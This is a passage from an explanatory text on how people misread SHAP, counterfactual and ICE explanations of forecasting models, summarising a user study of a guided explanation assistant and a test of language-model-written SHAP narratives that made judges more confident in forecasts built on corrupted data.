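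Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from a correct explanation if they use it to answer a question it doesn't address. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scores requests for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. The first showed SHAP values. The second was a counterfactual, which lists the smallest changes that would lead to a different result. The third showed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

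For each explanation, the researchers asked the same four questions, some of which it could not answer. Participants rarely noticed. They usually made up a plausible rule for reading the answer off the plot. Each of their mistakes has an equivalent in forecasting:

- **Which way to change a feature.** Four people tried to work this out from SHAP values. One argued that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". In a bicycle-hire forecast for a 36°C afternoon, temperature might have a SHAP value of −60 because it is too hot to cycle. By the same argument, even hotter weather would raise the forecast.
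- **What to change to reach a target.** Three people treated SHAP values as instructions for getting a better score. Suppose rain always lowers a model's forecast by 100 hires, and it rains on a fifth of the days in the background data. The base value already includes an average loss of 20, so rain's SHAP value on a wet day is −80. A planner might conclude that the forecast would be 80 higher if the day were dry, but it would be 100 higher.
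- **Importance from the smallest change.** Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. A forecast of 450 hires might rise to 500 with slightly lower humidity, even though the time of day has a much larger SHAP value.
- **Importance from a steep curve.** All nine people ranked features by the shape of their ICE curves. In a load forecast, the curve for temperature may be steep, but on a day of average temperature its SHAP value can be close to zero.
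- **From one case to all cases.** All nine people expected one applicant's curves to apply to others. In the earlier load example, cold weather added less to the forecast once the model also knew about the holiday.

The researchers then showed all three explanations together. These gave people enough information to answer every question but did not reliably correct their mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and took any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. An ordinary chat assistant that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read about feature importance but still preferred to get it from the ICE curves.

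Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to hear why their first reading was wrong. They built a guided assistant that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the assistant explains why and shows one that can. For the rain example, it might say that a SHAP value compares the day with an average one, and show the forecast for the same day without rain.

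They tested this online with 316 other people, who saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. Some had no assistant, some had one that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full version. People with an assistant used it while they studied two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. For six of these questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

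| Questions answered correctly | No assistant | Limits only | Limits and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, questions it cannot answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, questions it cannot answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People scored much higher with the full assistant. Their scores rose even on the questions that SHAP can answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. They still missed about a third of the questions that SHAP cannot answer. Some of the gain may come from extra time, since people with the full assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without one spent about 10.

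The online test did not include an ordinary chat assistant, so the only evidence that guidance works better than ordinary chat comes from nine interviews. The test also measured how well people read an explanation, not whether they could find errors in the model. A planner who passed it would know what a SHAP plot of tomorrow's forecast doesn't show, but might still accept a badly wrong forecast.

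### SHAP values turned into text

Some systems use a language model to turn SHAP values into a short written explanation. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such texts on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The forecasts came from an XGBoost model that used the previous seven weeks' consumption, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the texts and also took the place of human readers in judging the forecasts, so the results only suggest what might happen with people.

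In one test, the judges had to place each forecast's error in one of four size categories. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, some judges received a text written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.90 with the wrong text and 3.95 with the correct one. The wrong text therefore also seemed to raise confidence, although its effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

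The most relevant test for an audit used corrupted inputs. The researchers made past consumption too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The texts described the false readings as if they made sense. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, the judges flagged only 15% of the forecasts based on corrupted data as unreliable with the text, compared with 30% without it.

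The judges also wrongly flagged fewer good forecasts when they had the text (1.7% instead of 5%). But the text roughly tripled the odds that a judge would answer "reliable" for good and corrupted forecasts alike, so it didn't help the judges tell the two apart.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning for unusual inputs, which readers would see before the text. Such a warning doesn't need SHAP, because comparing a household's recorded consumption in January with the same weeks in earlier years would show that it was closer to the household's usual level in July.
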